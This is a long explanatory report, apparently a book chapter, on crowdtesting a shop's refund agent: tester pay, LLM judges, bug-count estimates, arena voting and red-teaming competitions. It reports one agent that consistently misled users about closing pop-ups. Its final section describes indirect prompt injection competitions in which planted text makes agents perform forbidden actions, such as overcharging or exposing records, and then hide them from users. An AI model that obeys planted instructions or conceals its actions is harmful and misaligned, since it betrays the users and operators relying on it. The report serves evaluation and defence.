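The shop should calculate a scenario's failure rate only from sessions in which testers were assigned to it, counting only each tester's first attempt. A tester who discovers that mentioning a lawyer produces a refund may try it ten more times, and other testers may copy the trick if they can read the report. Those sessions help explain the fault, but counting them would exaggerate how often customers encounter it. Failures found during free exploration need their own scenario before the shop can calculate their rate.

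### Paying testers

Wang and colleagues describe three common ways to pay testers. A platform can pay for every report, for every report that contains a bug, or only for the first report of each bug. A typical crowdtest on Baidu's platform cost about 3,000 yuan in payments to testers, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*. Crowdtests averaged 213 reports, so each report cost about 14 yuan, or a little over $2.

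Paying testers per bug makes less sense when finding one depends on luck. If 20 testers request the late refund with equal care, on average one will receive it. Only that tester would be paid, although the shop needs all 20 sessions to estimate the failure rate.

Paying testers for bugs also encourages them to repeat a request until the agent fails. At a 5% failure rate, this takes 20 attempts on average. If the tester submits only the last conversation, the shop sees one failure in one session. Paying only for the first report of a bug gives a second tester who sees the same failure no reason to report it.

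The amounts would be hard to set as well. At the $15 an hour assumed earlier, a ten-minute session costs $2.50. If the shop paid only for wrong refunds, it would have to pay $50 for each one to give testers the same average income, and 36% of testers would still earn nothing after 20 sessions. If a new version of the agent reduced the failure rate to 1%, the payment would have to rise to $250.

A fixed fee for each complete, logged session avoids these problems. Platforms that pay for every report already do something similar, because a report on Baidu's platform could contain no bug. A fixed fee gives testers a reason to hurry, so the shop should require them to pursue the request until the agent settles it or hands it over. The shop could also pay a bonus for the first report of each kind of failure, once the trajectory confirms it. This recommendation is based only on reasoning about incentives.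 Wang and colleagues discuss how each scheme affects the cost of a crowdtest but don't compare how testers behave under them.

### Grading reports with language models

A shop that receives hundreds of reports may want a language model to read them first. Wang, Zhao and colleagues built a set of LLM judges that score ordinary crowdtesting reports in three ways:

- Text quality measures whether the report is clear and complete. Two language models answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a third settles their disagreements. In one example, one model accepted "Android Phone" as a specific description of the environment and another did not. The third agreed with the stricter model.
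- Coverage is the share of the app's required functions that the tester's cases exercise. A language model breaks the requirements document down into single functions and matches each test case to them.
- Rarity rewards testers for finding defects that few others found. A language model groups similar defects, and the system divides a maximum score by the number of reports in each group.

The judges agreed well with the average scores of six testing experts on three crowdtests. *More than a Judge*, a follow-up by the same team, reports quadratic weighted kappas of 0.70–0.82 for text quality and 0.89–0.97 for coverage. This is a version of κ for graded scores in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The judges were also 5 to 90 times faster than people.

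Individual experts agreed with one another only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.49–0.63 according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Averaging six experts' judgments produces a steadier standard than any one reviewer could. The survey also reports that nobody compared the rarity scores directly with human judgments.

The follow-up tested whether feedback from the judges helps testers write better reports. Twenty testers from a Chinese crowdtesting platform took part, in two groups of ten. Both groups tested three apps: a management system, an online shop and a utility. After the first app, Group A received feedback and revised its reports before testing the second. Group B tested the second app without any feedback, then received feedback on its reports on that app. Both groups then tested the third app.

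| Comparison | Text quality (out of 100) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first app, before and after feedback | 82.8 → 91.5 | 75.4% → 96.3% |
| Group B, second app, before and after feedback | 79.0 → 89.4 | 93.4% → 99.4% |
| First reports on the second app, Group A against Group B | 87.5 against 79.0 | 90.0% against 93.4% |

Feedback clearly helped testers satisfy the judges when they revised their reports, but the evidence that they learned something lasting is weaker. On the second app, Group A's first reports scored 8.5 points higher than Group B's for text quality, but the gap shrinks to 4.3 points without one Group B tester who scored 41. *More than a Judge* recalculates coverage without a very low scorer in Group A, which turns Group A's deficit into a small lead, but it makes no similar adjustment for text quality.

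Both groups also did better on the third app than on the first, by 5 points for text quality and 7 for coverage, but by then they had more practice, and the app was different. The same judges wrote the feedback and graded the results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the judges like. Of the 17 testers who answered a questionnaire, 16 had also used other AI tools during the tasks.

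All of this work concerned ordinary apps. The judges assess whether a bug is reproducible from the text alone, by looking for features such as numbered steps, preconditions and a screenshot. For the refund agent, they would give a high score to a well-written account of a refund that never happened, and a low score to "it gave me the money lol" from a tester who had found a serious fault. The shop should check the trajectory before it considers how well the tester writes.

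The rarity score would be misleading too. In an example with eight groups of defects, a defect in one report was worth 12.5 points and one in 16 reports was worth 0.78. With an agent, a failure that 16 testers encountered probably affects the most customers. A rare failure may be serious, but the tester may have found it by luck.

The coverage score is more useful. The shop could break down its refund policy in the same way to see which clauses no tester has tried, such as the rule for gifts. One session shows only that somebody tried a clause, so the shop should record the number of sessions for each clause rather than mark it as covered.

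### Estimating how many bugs remain

A manager who wants to close a crowdtest would like to know how many bugs the testers have missed. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate this from how often testers find the same bugs again. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks. The simplest formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

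where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in the two catches, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one group of testers finds ten bugs and another finds eight, of which four are the same. The first group had found half of the second group's bugs, so it has probably found about half of all bugs, and N = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20.

iSENSE applies this idea to reports as they arrive. It treats each small batch of reports as a catch and uses a formula that allows some bugs to be easier to find than others and some batches to find more than others:

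N = D / C + (f₁ / C) × γ²

C = 1 − f₁ / Σ k f_k

γ² = max{(D / C) × Σ k(k − 1) f_k / (2 × Σ_{i<j} n_i n_j) − 1, 0}

D is the number of different bugs found so far, f_k is the number found in exactly k batches, and n_j is the number found in batch j. C estimates how complete the search is. If many bugs have appeared in only one batch, C is low and the formula predicts that many more remain to be found. The term γ² raises the estimate when some bugs are much easier to find than others.

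In Wang and colleagues' example, six batches have produced 12 bugs. Seven bugs appeared in only one batch each, two in two batches, two in three and one in five. That makes 7 + 4 + 6 + 5 = 22 sightings, so C = 1 − 7/22 = 0.68 and D / C = 17.6. The batches contained 3, 2, 2, 5, 6 and 4 bugs, which gives γ² = 17.6 × 36 / 390 − 1 = 0.62. The second part of the formula adds 7 / 0.68 × 0.62 = 6.4, so the estimated total is 24 bugs. The testers have apparently found half of them, so the manager should keep the test open.

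### How well the estimate works for apps

Wang and colleagues tested iSENSE on the 218 Baidu crowdtests, which contained 46,434 reports. In their 2018 preprint, the median error in the second half of a test was under 3%, both for the number of bugs and for the number of reports needed to find more. In the version published in 2019, it was under 6%. One likely reason is that positive and negative errors could offset each other in the preprint, while the published version ignored the sign. Early estimates were much less accurate, with a median error of 22% in the published version after the first 20% of reports.

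Both versions define the true number of bugs as the number that testers eventually reported. A bug that nobody found therefore doesn't count as an error in the estimate, and the estimate naturally gets closer to the final count as the test nears its end. According to a footnote in the published paper, iSENSE predicts only the bugs that the crowdtest would uncover.

iSENSE closes a test automatically when the number of bugs found equals the estimate and the estimate has stayed the same for two batches. In the median crowdtest, stopping then caught all the bugs that testers eventually reported and saved 30% of the cost. In the preprint, the share of bugs found had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

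A much simpler rule, which closes a test after a fixed number of reports in a row (usually 18 to 21) contain nothing new, may be nearly as useful. For *Crowdtesting*, the same group compared it with seven other stopping rules on the same 218 tests. Under the simple rule, testers found a median of 91% of the bugs, and stopping early saved 49% of the cost. The more complicated capture-recapture formulas did no better. The simplest of them also tended to underestimate the total number of bugs. When the researchers used it to stop at an estimated 80% of the bugs, testers had found a median of only 65%.

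All eight rules had trouble with tests in which new bugs stopped arriving for a while and then started again, which happened in 19 of the 218 tests (8.7%). Wang, Menzies and colleagues later added a check on how much of the app testers had covered and software that automatically recognizes duplicate reports, in *iSENSE2.0*. On 306 crowdtests with 56,920 reports, the new system again found a median of 100% of the bugs and saved 30% of the cost. Its performance was not significantly different from iSENSE's, but it didn't need anyone to label duplicates.

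### Why agents can mislead the estimate

These experiments covered mobile apps, so the consequences for agents are inferred from how the formulas work. The examples below use invented numbers.

The chance of finding a fault in one session is the chance that the tester reaches the right situation, multiplied by the chance that the agent fails there. In an ordinary app, the chance of failure in that situation is usually close to 100%. Suppose a tenth of testers request a late refund in a crowdtest with 213 sessions. An app that always mishandled such requests would fail about 21 times. An agent that mishandles 5% of them would fail about once, and it would have a 34% chance of not failing at all.

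Capture-recapture can badly undercount such failures. Suppose an agent has 20 common faults, each appearing in 5% of sessions, and 100 rare faults, each appearing in 0.05% of sessions because 1% of customers reach the situation and the agent fails there 5% of the time. After 200 sessions, testers will on average have found all 20 common faults and nine or ten of the rare ones. Putting these average counts into iSENSE's formula gives an estimate of about 35 faults in total. The manager would conclude that testers had found 85% of the faults, when they had actually found 25%.

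Another formula in *Crowdtesting* adds f₁² / (2f₂) to the number of faults found. It would give about 113 here, close to the true total of 120. However, f₂, the number of faults seen exactly twice, averages about 0.5 in this example and is zero in roughly six crowdtests out of ten, which leaves the formula undefined. The simple stopping rule can also miss rare faults, because a fault that appears in 0.5% of sessions has a 91% chance of not appearing in any of 19 sessions. Ordinary software can have many rare bugs too, but an agent can fail rarely even on a common request.

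Capture-recapture also requires a closed population, meaning that no faults appear or disappear during the test. A model update breaks this condition. Suppose the agent has ten faults and one group of testers finds them all. An update then removes five and adds five new ones, and a second group again finds all ten. Only five faults appear in both groups' reports, so the simple formula gives 10 × 10 / 5 = 20, although neither version had more than ten. The shop should therefore start a new count after any change.

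The estimate also depends on what the manager counts as the same fault. Two testers may both receive $80 for shoes that arrived too late, one because the agent misread the delivery date and the other because it gave in to a threat. Suppose two groups of testers each find ten failures. If the manager groups the failures by what the agent did wrong, eight might match, which gives an estimate of 12.5, but grouping them by apparent cause might leave only two matches and an estimate of 50. App developers face the same choice but can often settle it by finding the faulty code, whereas with an agent there may be no line of code that separates the two causes.

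### A stopping rule for the refund agent

The shop doesn't need to know the number of faults to decide whether to continue. It can instead estimate how often customers would encounter a failure that no tester has seen. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of faults seen exactly once by the number of sessions:

rate of unseen failures ≈ f₁ / n

In the example with 120 faults, testers will have seen about nine faults exactly once in 200 sessions, so the estimate is 9 / 200, or 4.5%. The true figure is also 4.5%, because about 90 faults remain undiscovered and each appears in 0.05% of sessions. With 2,000 conversations a month, the shop could expect about 90 failures a month of kinds its testers never reported, even if it fixed everything they did report.

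The estimated rate is still uncertain. If nine faults have each appeared once, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%. If the shop would accept no more than 1%, it should continue testing. It also needs the log of successful sessions for this calculation, because n includes them.

The result applies only to customers who behave like the testers, so the shop should use sessions in which testers chose their own requests. Sessions from the 50 assigned scenarios would mostly show whether repeating those scenarios could still turn up anything new. Before closing the test, the shop should also look for policy clauses that few testers tried and have some people try them.

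The estimate doesn't account for how serious an unseen failure is. A rate of 1% could be acceptable for slightly rude replies but far too high for refunds to strangers.

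## Using crowd votes to compare agents

Suppose the shop has two versions of its refund agent, and both pass the same share of the 50 scenarios. One may still explain a refusal more clearly or ask fewer pointless questions. No answer key covers such differences, but customers notice them. The shop can give both versions the same request, show a tester the two results without saying which version produced which, and ask which is better.

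Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, popularized this kind of blind pairwise voting for language models. Anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. Newer arenas do the same for agents, and their voters compare finished work such as a data analysis or a website.

### From votes to ratings

Suppose version A wins 60 of 100 votes against version B. The standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. An exact calculation puts the lower end at 49.7%, just below an even split, so the evidence for A's lead is borderline. If voters truly prefer A 60% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting that preference requires about 190 votes. If they prefer A only 55% of the time, it requires about 780.

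With more than two agents, the share of votes won can mislead, because some agents face stronger opponents than others. Most arenas therefore use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each agent a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A program then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. If B is also 1.5 times as strong as C, A is 2.25 times as strong as C. The model therefore predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

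Arenas usually convert strengths to ratings like those in chess:

R = constant + 400 × log₁₀(s)

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 60–40 result is a lead of 70 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 144. An agent that won every vote would get an infinite rating, so many arenas add a small penalty that pulls all ratings toward the average.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If voters prefer A to B for its charts, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its speed, no set of ratings can describe their preferences.

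### What DSArena's users preferred

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) describes an arena for data-analysis agents. A user uploads a dataset, writes a request and chooses one of 12 models. The platform picks a second model and gives both the same task in the same scaffold. The user then compares the two complete analyses, including reports, code and charts, without knowing which model produced which. On average, an analysis took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and a PDF report was 13 pages long.

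Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes. These were the top three models and the bottom one.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,858 | 1,813–1,913 | 324 of 366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,725 | 1,683–1,768 | 433 of 551 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,640 | 1,571–1,713 | 105 of 147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,164 | 1,107–1,213 | 43 of 297 |

The 133-point gap between the top two models means that Claude Opus 5 would win about 68% of votes against GPT-5.6 Sol. The order in the middle is much less certain, because the intervals of the models ranked fifth to eighth all overlap. Gemini's last place is hard to interpret because it ran at a low reasoning setting, while the three GPT-5.6 models ran at a high one. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, since they are calculated as if every vote were independent, even though users cast 2.6 votes each on average.

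Voters gave optional reasons in 1,751 comparisons. They chose "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48% and "better charts" in 32%, and mentioned speed in only 11%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating when voters cited accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts. A user who cares mainly about accuracy might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in second place.

Sun and colleagues also looked for measurable features of the winning analyses. The analysis that took longer to run won 69% of the time, as did the one with more tables. Better models may take longer, so they fitted a second statistical model that accounted for which models were competing and for nine features at once. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between two analyses, multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68 for figures, 1.59 for running time and 1.58 for tables. An analysis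 with one standard deviation more figures would therefore win about 63% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Longer text had no clear effect of its own.

This does not prove that adding charts wins votes. An agent may have produced more charts because it examined the data more thoroughly, and voters may have rewarded the thoroughness. A company could test this by adding charts to half of a set of otherwise identical reports and checking whether the reports with added charts won more often.

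### Where people and LLM judges disagree

Sun and colleagues then asked three language models to judge 500 of the pairs. Each agreed with the human vote 66–67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows how often people and the models chose the analysis with a given feature.

| Feature | People | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
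| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Shorter run | 37.4% | 31.1% |

The percentages in the people's column don't match the full data. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more pages won only 50.4% of the time, and the one with more figures won 57.2%. The differences between the column and the full data are too large to be chance, so either the 500 pairs were unusual or the researchers counted these features differently. The contrast between people and judges still holds for the 500 pairs, but it may be larger or smaller across DSArena as a whole.

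In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 78%, 68% and 78% of these cases, while people chose it in 41%. In one pair about survival analysis, which studies how long it takes until something happens, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two explained that it dealt properly with subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended.

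This is weak evidence that people ignore errors. With 37 pairs, the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 26% to 57%, which includes an even split. The judges also decided which report was more correct, and no expert checked their verdicts, so the comparison was bound to favour them. The result does suggest that a vote is a poor way to find statistical mistakes, since users who could spot them might not have needed the agent.

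### Judging a website by using it

A voter can also open a website and click on things, which reveals faults that are hard to find in code. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,858 votes from July 2026 on Code Arena, where two anonymous models each build a website from the same request. Several of the researchers work at Arena, the company that runs it. They kept only comparisons in which both websites opened, the voter chose a winner, and between 60 seconds and 10 minutes passed before the vote. The median time before a vote was 188 seconds.

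Researchers tested whether an LLM judge agrees more with voters if an agent first tries the website. When Gemini 3 Flash read only the code, it matched the vote 65.6% of the time. A screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and a recording of up to 30 actions on the site raised it to 69.1%. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, neither addition helped. Across all the judging methods tested, recordings improved on screenshots most for simulations and games, where quality depends largely on how things move and respond.

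The same researchers tested correctness separately, on 412 requirements for computer games, of which 323 were broken. A judge that only inspected the code recognized 63.0% of the broken requirements, and one that also played the game recognized 71.1%. Both recognized more than 90% of the working ones. Chi and colleagues report overall accuracies of 77.0% and 81.6%, which give equal weight to the broken and working groups. If each requirement counted equally, the accuracies would be about 69% and 76%.

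Crowd votes can also differ sharply from the results of correctness tests. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding agents that built browser games from written descriptions. Automated tests checked the games' rules without using the screen image, and players voted blind between two games built for the same task.

| Model | Score on functional tests | Expected share of votes against an average opponent |
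|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 35.8% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra did equally well on the tests, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents checked their work differently. Kimi K3 spent 64% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while Astra spent almost 90% on full builds and live tests, which can reveal bad controls or a badly placed camera.

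The refund shop could apply this by letting testers use the result as a customer would. After each conversation, they could open the fictional customer's account, look at the simulated card statement and read the confirmation email. Testers who saw only the chat would be voting on the agent's description of what it did.

### CoArena's voting rules

*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for agents that operate a computer. The arena belongs to Coasty, the company where Kovuru and Jannu work. The paper contains a detailed design but no measured results, and its example ratings come from invented votes.

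A comparison in CoArena works as follows:

1. A user submits a task, and the software chooses two agents without regard to anything the user entered.
2. Both agents start together on separate, newly created desktops, with the same instructions, files, tools and limits on time and steps.
3. A judge watches replays of both runs and opens the delivered files. The judge then picks a side, declares a tie, rejects both or abstains.
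4. A random share of comparisons goes to three judges instead of one. A side wins only if it gets more votes than the other side, and more than the ties and rejections combined.

The rules exclude a vote if the replay reveals a model's name, if one agent never ran because of an outage, or if the judge voted faster than anyone could have read the results. The leaderboard shows a range of ranks for an agent when the votes cannot establish its exact rank. In an invented example with 211 votes on five agents, the top agent gets "1 to 2" and the next "1 to 3". If only three people had cast all 211 votes, CoArena would publish no intervals, because three people's preferences are weak evidence of what others prefer.

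Having more than one person judge the same pair of runs is a practice worth copying, because people often disagree. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked new voters to compare 25 pairs of runs by web-browsing agents. Two voters agreed 57.6% of the time, or 83% when neither called a tie, so most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to matter. DSArena collected only one vote per pair, so some of the disagreement between its users and the LLM judges may reflect the usual disagreement between people.

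If an independent judge has voted, CoArena ignores the vote of the person who submitted the task. This protects against users who favour an agent, but it gives up one of the main advantages of voting, which is that the submitter knows what the work was for and doesn't have to guess. Recording both votes would show how often they differ.

### Criticism of arena leaderboards

The most detailed criticism concerns Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data covering 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

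Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can inflate a score even if the versions are identical, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the highest score among 27 identical copies would average about 20 points above their true rating.

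Arena replied that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the best of many scores turns ordinary noise into an advantage. Arena also calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points once a model has 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This addresses the problem directly if the new votes replace or outweigh the old ones.

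The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. They also counted 205 models that had effectively stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, that any company may test privately if there is capacity, and that it would label retired models clearly. It also said that open models received 40.9% of the votes, not the estimated 8.8%. Most of that gap comes from how "open" is defined, since the published paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and models with downloadable weights at another 29.7%.

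Arena and its critics also disagree about what a high score means. Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, and its win rate on a set of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that those answers had been judged by a language model rather than by people. According to The Decoder, the company also argued that it is good if testing helps models match millions of people's preferences. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues instead that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. This objection applies less to DSArena, whose users brought their own data and waited for a complete analysis, but a wrong analysis could still persuade them.

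The shop could easily repeat the private-testing mistake on a small scale. Suppose it writes ten new versions of its instructions and collects 100 votes on each against the current version. Even if all ten are only as good as the current one, the version with the most wins will get about 58% of its votes on average. The shop should therefore hold a new vote on that version before concluding that it is better.

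### What voters miss in a refund conversation

Voting suits the parts of the agent's work that have no single right answer, such as how clearly it explains a refusal. But the customer's interests can conflict with the shop's, so a tester playing the customer with the 40-day-old shoes may well prefer the agent that refunds them against the shop's policy.

Voters also tend to believe what an agent tells them. The top-rated agent in BrowserArena ran on DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models that could not see the screen. In later tests, Anupam and colleagues found that it consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners, which it could not detect. The leaderboard had only 109 votes, or about 11 for each pair of models, so R1's first place was uncertain. But these voters could watch recordings of every step. Users who see only a chat would find it much harder to notice a refund to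 the wrong card or a changed address.

The shop should therefore check the database and the identity rule first, and ask for votes only on pairs where both runs passed. It should report each version's success rate separately, because votes on these pairs don't show how often each version fails.

Votes also provide very little information about consistency. For example, agents A and B could both pass 80% of single runs, even though A might fail any scenario on a given run and B always fails the same ten. If voters always prefer a successful run to a failed one, each agent wins 16% of the comparisons and the other 68% are ties, so both get the same rating.

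Rare failures hardly affect a rating either. An agent that sends money to a stranger in one run out of 300 has a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 100 comparisons. It would usually lose one vote for such a failure, which would lower its rating by about 7 points, while the margin of error after 100 votes is at least 68 points.

Asking three people to judge the same pair measures whether the voters agree, not whether the agent would do the same thing again. Testing the agent's consistency requires new runs, which can take a long time. Bai and colleagues name evaluation time as the main limitation of their arena, because every game needs its own tests, a recorded play session and votes. The refund shop can use its automated runs to check consistency and use its testers' votes only to judge the quality of the conversation.

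## Using open competitions to find harmful actions

A single harmful action, such as giving a refund to a stranger, hardly changes an agent's crowd rating, and ordinary testers may never cause one because most of them behave like customers. Open red-teaming competitions, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, are designed to find such failures. The organizers publish a list of forbidden actions, let anyone try to make an agent perform them, and award prizes for successes that a judge confirms. The two largest crowd tests of agents so far were competitions of this kind.

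### How the two competitions worked

Both competitions took place on the website of Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. It had 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a set of rules and a forbidden outcome. In one, an agent that kept medical records was not allowed to show one patient's records to another. In another, a sales agent was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and participants tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. Some scenarios let participants talk to the agent. In others, they could only plant text in material that the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, a method called indirect prompt injection. The website hid the names of the 22 models being tested.

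The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned automated tools and rewarded variety by giving participants credit only once for each combination of model and forbidden action. The organizers also set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that an agent refused.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, whose results appeared in March 2026. The competition covered only indirect attacks. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed the forbidden action and then hid it from the user. For example, an agent that sorts email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

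| | 2025 challenge | Competition published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Confirmed violations | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Violations per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

### How judges confirmed a violation

The 2025 challenge used a program, a panel of three language models, or both to judge each submission. The program checked facts such as whether the agent had opened another patient's record, and the panel decided by majority vote. Participants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

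The second competition used a similar combination. A program compared the agent's actions with the forbidden action, and an LLM judge scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including whether the reply hid what had happened. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the LLM judge.

These judges made mistakes, and participants had a financial reason to find them. One scenario in 2025 forbade the agent to answer in French, and the judge accepted a reply that reached the required length by repeating a single French word. The insulin scenario required the agent to overcharge knowingly, but the judges accepted some cases in which it believed the price was legal. Participants had no reason to appeal decisions in their favor, so the appeals could not correct these errors, and the remaining mistakes probably inflate the count.

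A few false violations make little difference to a total of thousands. If the judges in the second competition had wrongly accepted 0.5% of the failed submissions, they would have added about 300 violations to the 8,648. But the most resistant model had only about 60 violations, so a few errors could change the conclusion about a particular scenario. Somebody should read the trajectory before the shop treats a violation as proven.

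### Why one violation is enough

A competition suits an agent that behaves differently from run to run, because one confirmed violation proves that the agent can commit it, even if the next 50 attempts don't reproduce it.

Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the same models. At least half of the reruns against the Claude and GPT models succeeded, but many failed. These failures help show how often an attack works, but they are not evidence about whether the original violation happened.

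Competitions can also find failures that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Suppose the refund agent pays a stranger only after an unusual kind of message that appears in one conversation out of 100,000, and then in only 20% of runs. Ordinary customers would trigger this failure once in 500,000 conversations, so 3,000 randomly chosen conversations would have a 0.6% chance of revealing it. But a participant who thought of the right message would have a 96% chance of causing the failure within 14 tries.

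Paying only for successes makes sense here because the shop wants participants to keep trying until something goes wrong, but it would spoil an estimate of how often ordinary testers see a failure. The prize money in the second competition came to less than $5 per confirmed violation, though many of the violations were variations on one another.

### What the success rate does not mean

In the example above, the participant's success rate against the agent is 20%, while the same agent's failure rate among customers is one in 500,000. The shop could not use the competition's records to calculate the second rate from the first, because participants and customers send different messages.

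The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the second competition, participants could chat with an agent, see what it did, then decide whether to submit the result for judging. The 8,648 violations are 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. For the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues report a rate of 12.7% per user session, though only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

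Successful participants reuse attacks that work. In the second competition, one person's 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, so a different crowd could have produced a different rate with the same agents.

Retrying matters even if the participant learns nothing along the way. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

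1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

An agent that resists 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once in 100 attempts. Its failure rate is 1% for a single attempt but 63% for 100, so a failure rate means little without the number of attempts.

Real tries are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the last figure would have been over 99%. One likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose half the scenarios have a 2% chance of being broken on each try and the other half are never broken. The average is again 1%, but after 100 tries only 43% of the scenarios will have been broken at least once. Participants who learn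 from failed tries have the opposite effect, because their later tries are more likely to succeed.

The second competition was unusually favourable to attackers. Participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organizers also asked the models' providers to switch off additional security filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and warn against treating them as measures of security in real use.

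A better attacker can succeed more often under the same conditions, so "upper bound" is too strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning and broke seven scenarios. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 19.5% of attempts against the same model and broke 36.

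For the same reason, a competition that finds no violations cannot show that an agent is safe. After 6,000 random conversations without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate among similar conversations below 0.05%. But the next attacker may try something no earlier attacker thought of. After 6,000 attempts failed in an open challenge, Willison (2026) still advised against deploying an agent where such an attack could cause irreversible damage.

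### Differences between models

Every model in both competitions failed at least once. In the 2025 challenge, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, participants got every model to perform every type of forbidden behaviour. In the second competition, which used models from 2025, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count toward the published results, while attacks on Gemini succeeded in all 37.

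Participants could choose which anonymous model to attack, but most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable throughout. The seventeenfold difference is therefore unlikely to come from uneven effort alone. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi, at 4.8%.

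Newer models have since replaced these. Gray Swan has run more competitions in 2026, but as of December 1 its *Latest News* listed no competition results after March. The more recent figures come from a benchmark that replays attacks from the competitions. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from July, and Anthropic's system card gives results from September.

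| Model | Version of the benchmark | Attacker succeeds in one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

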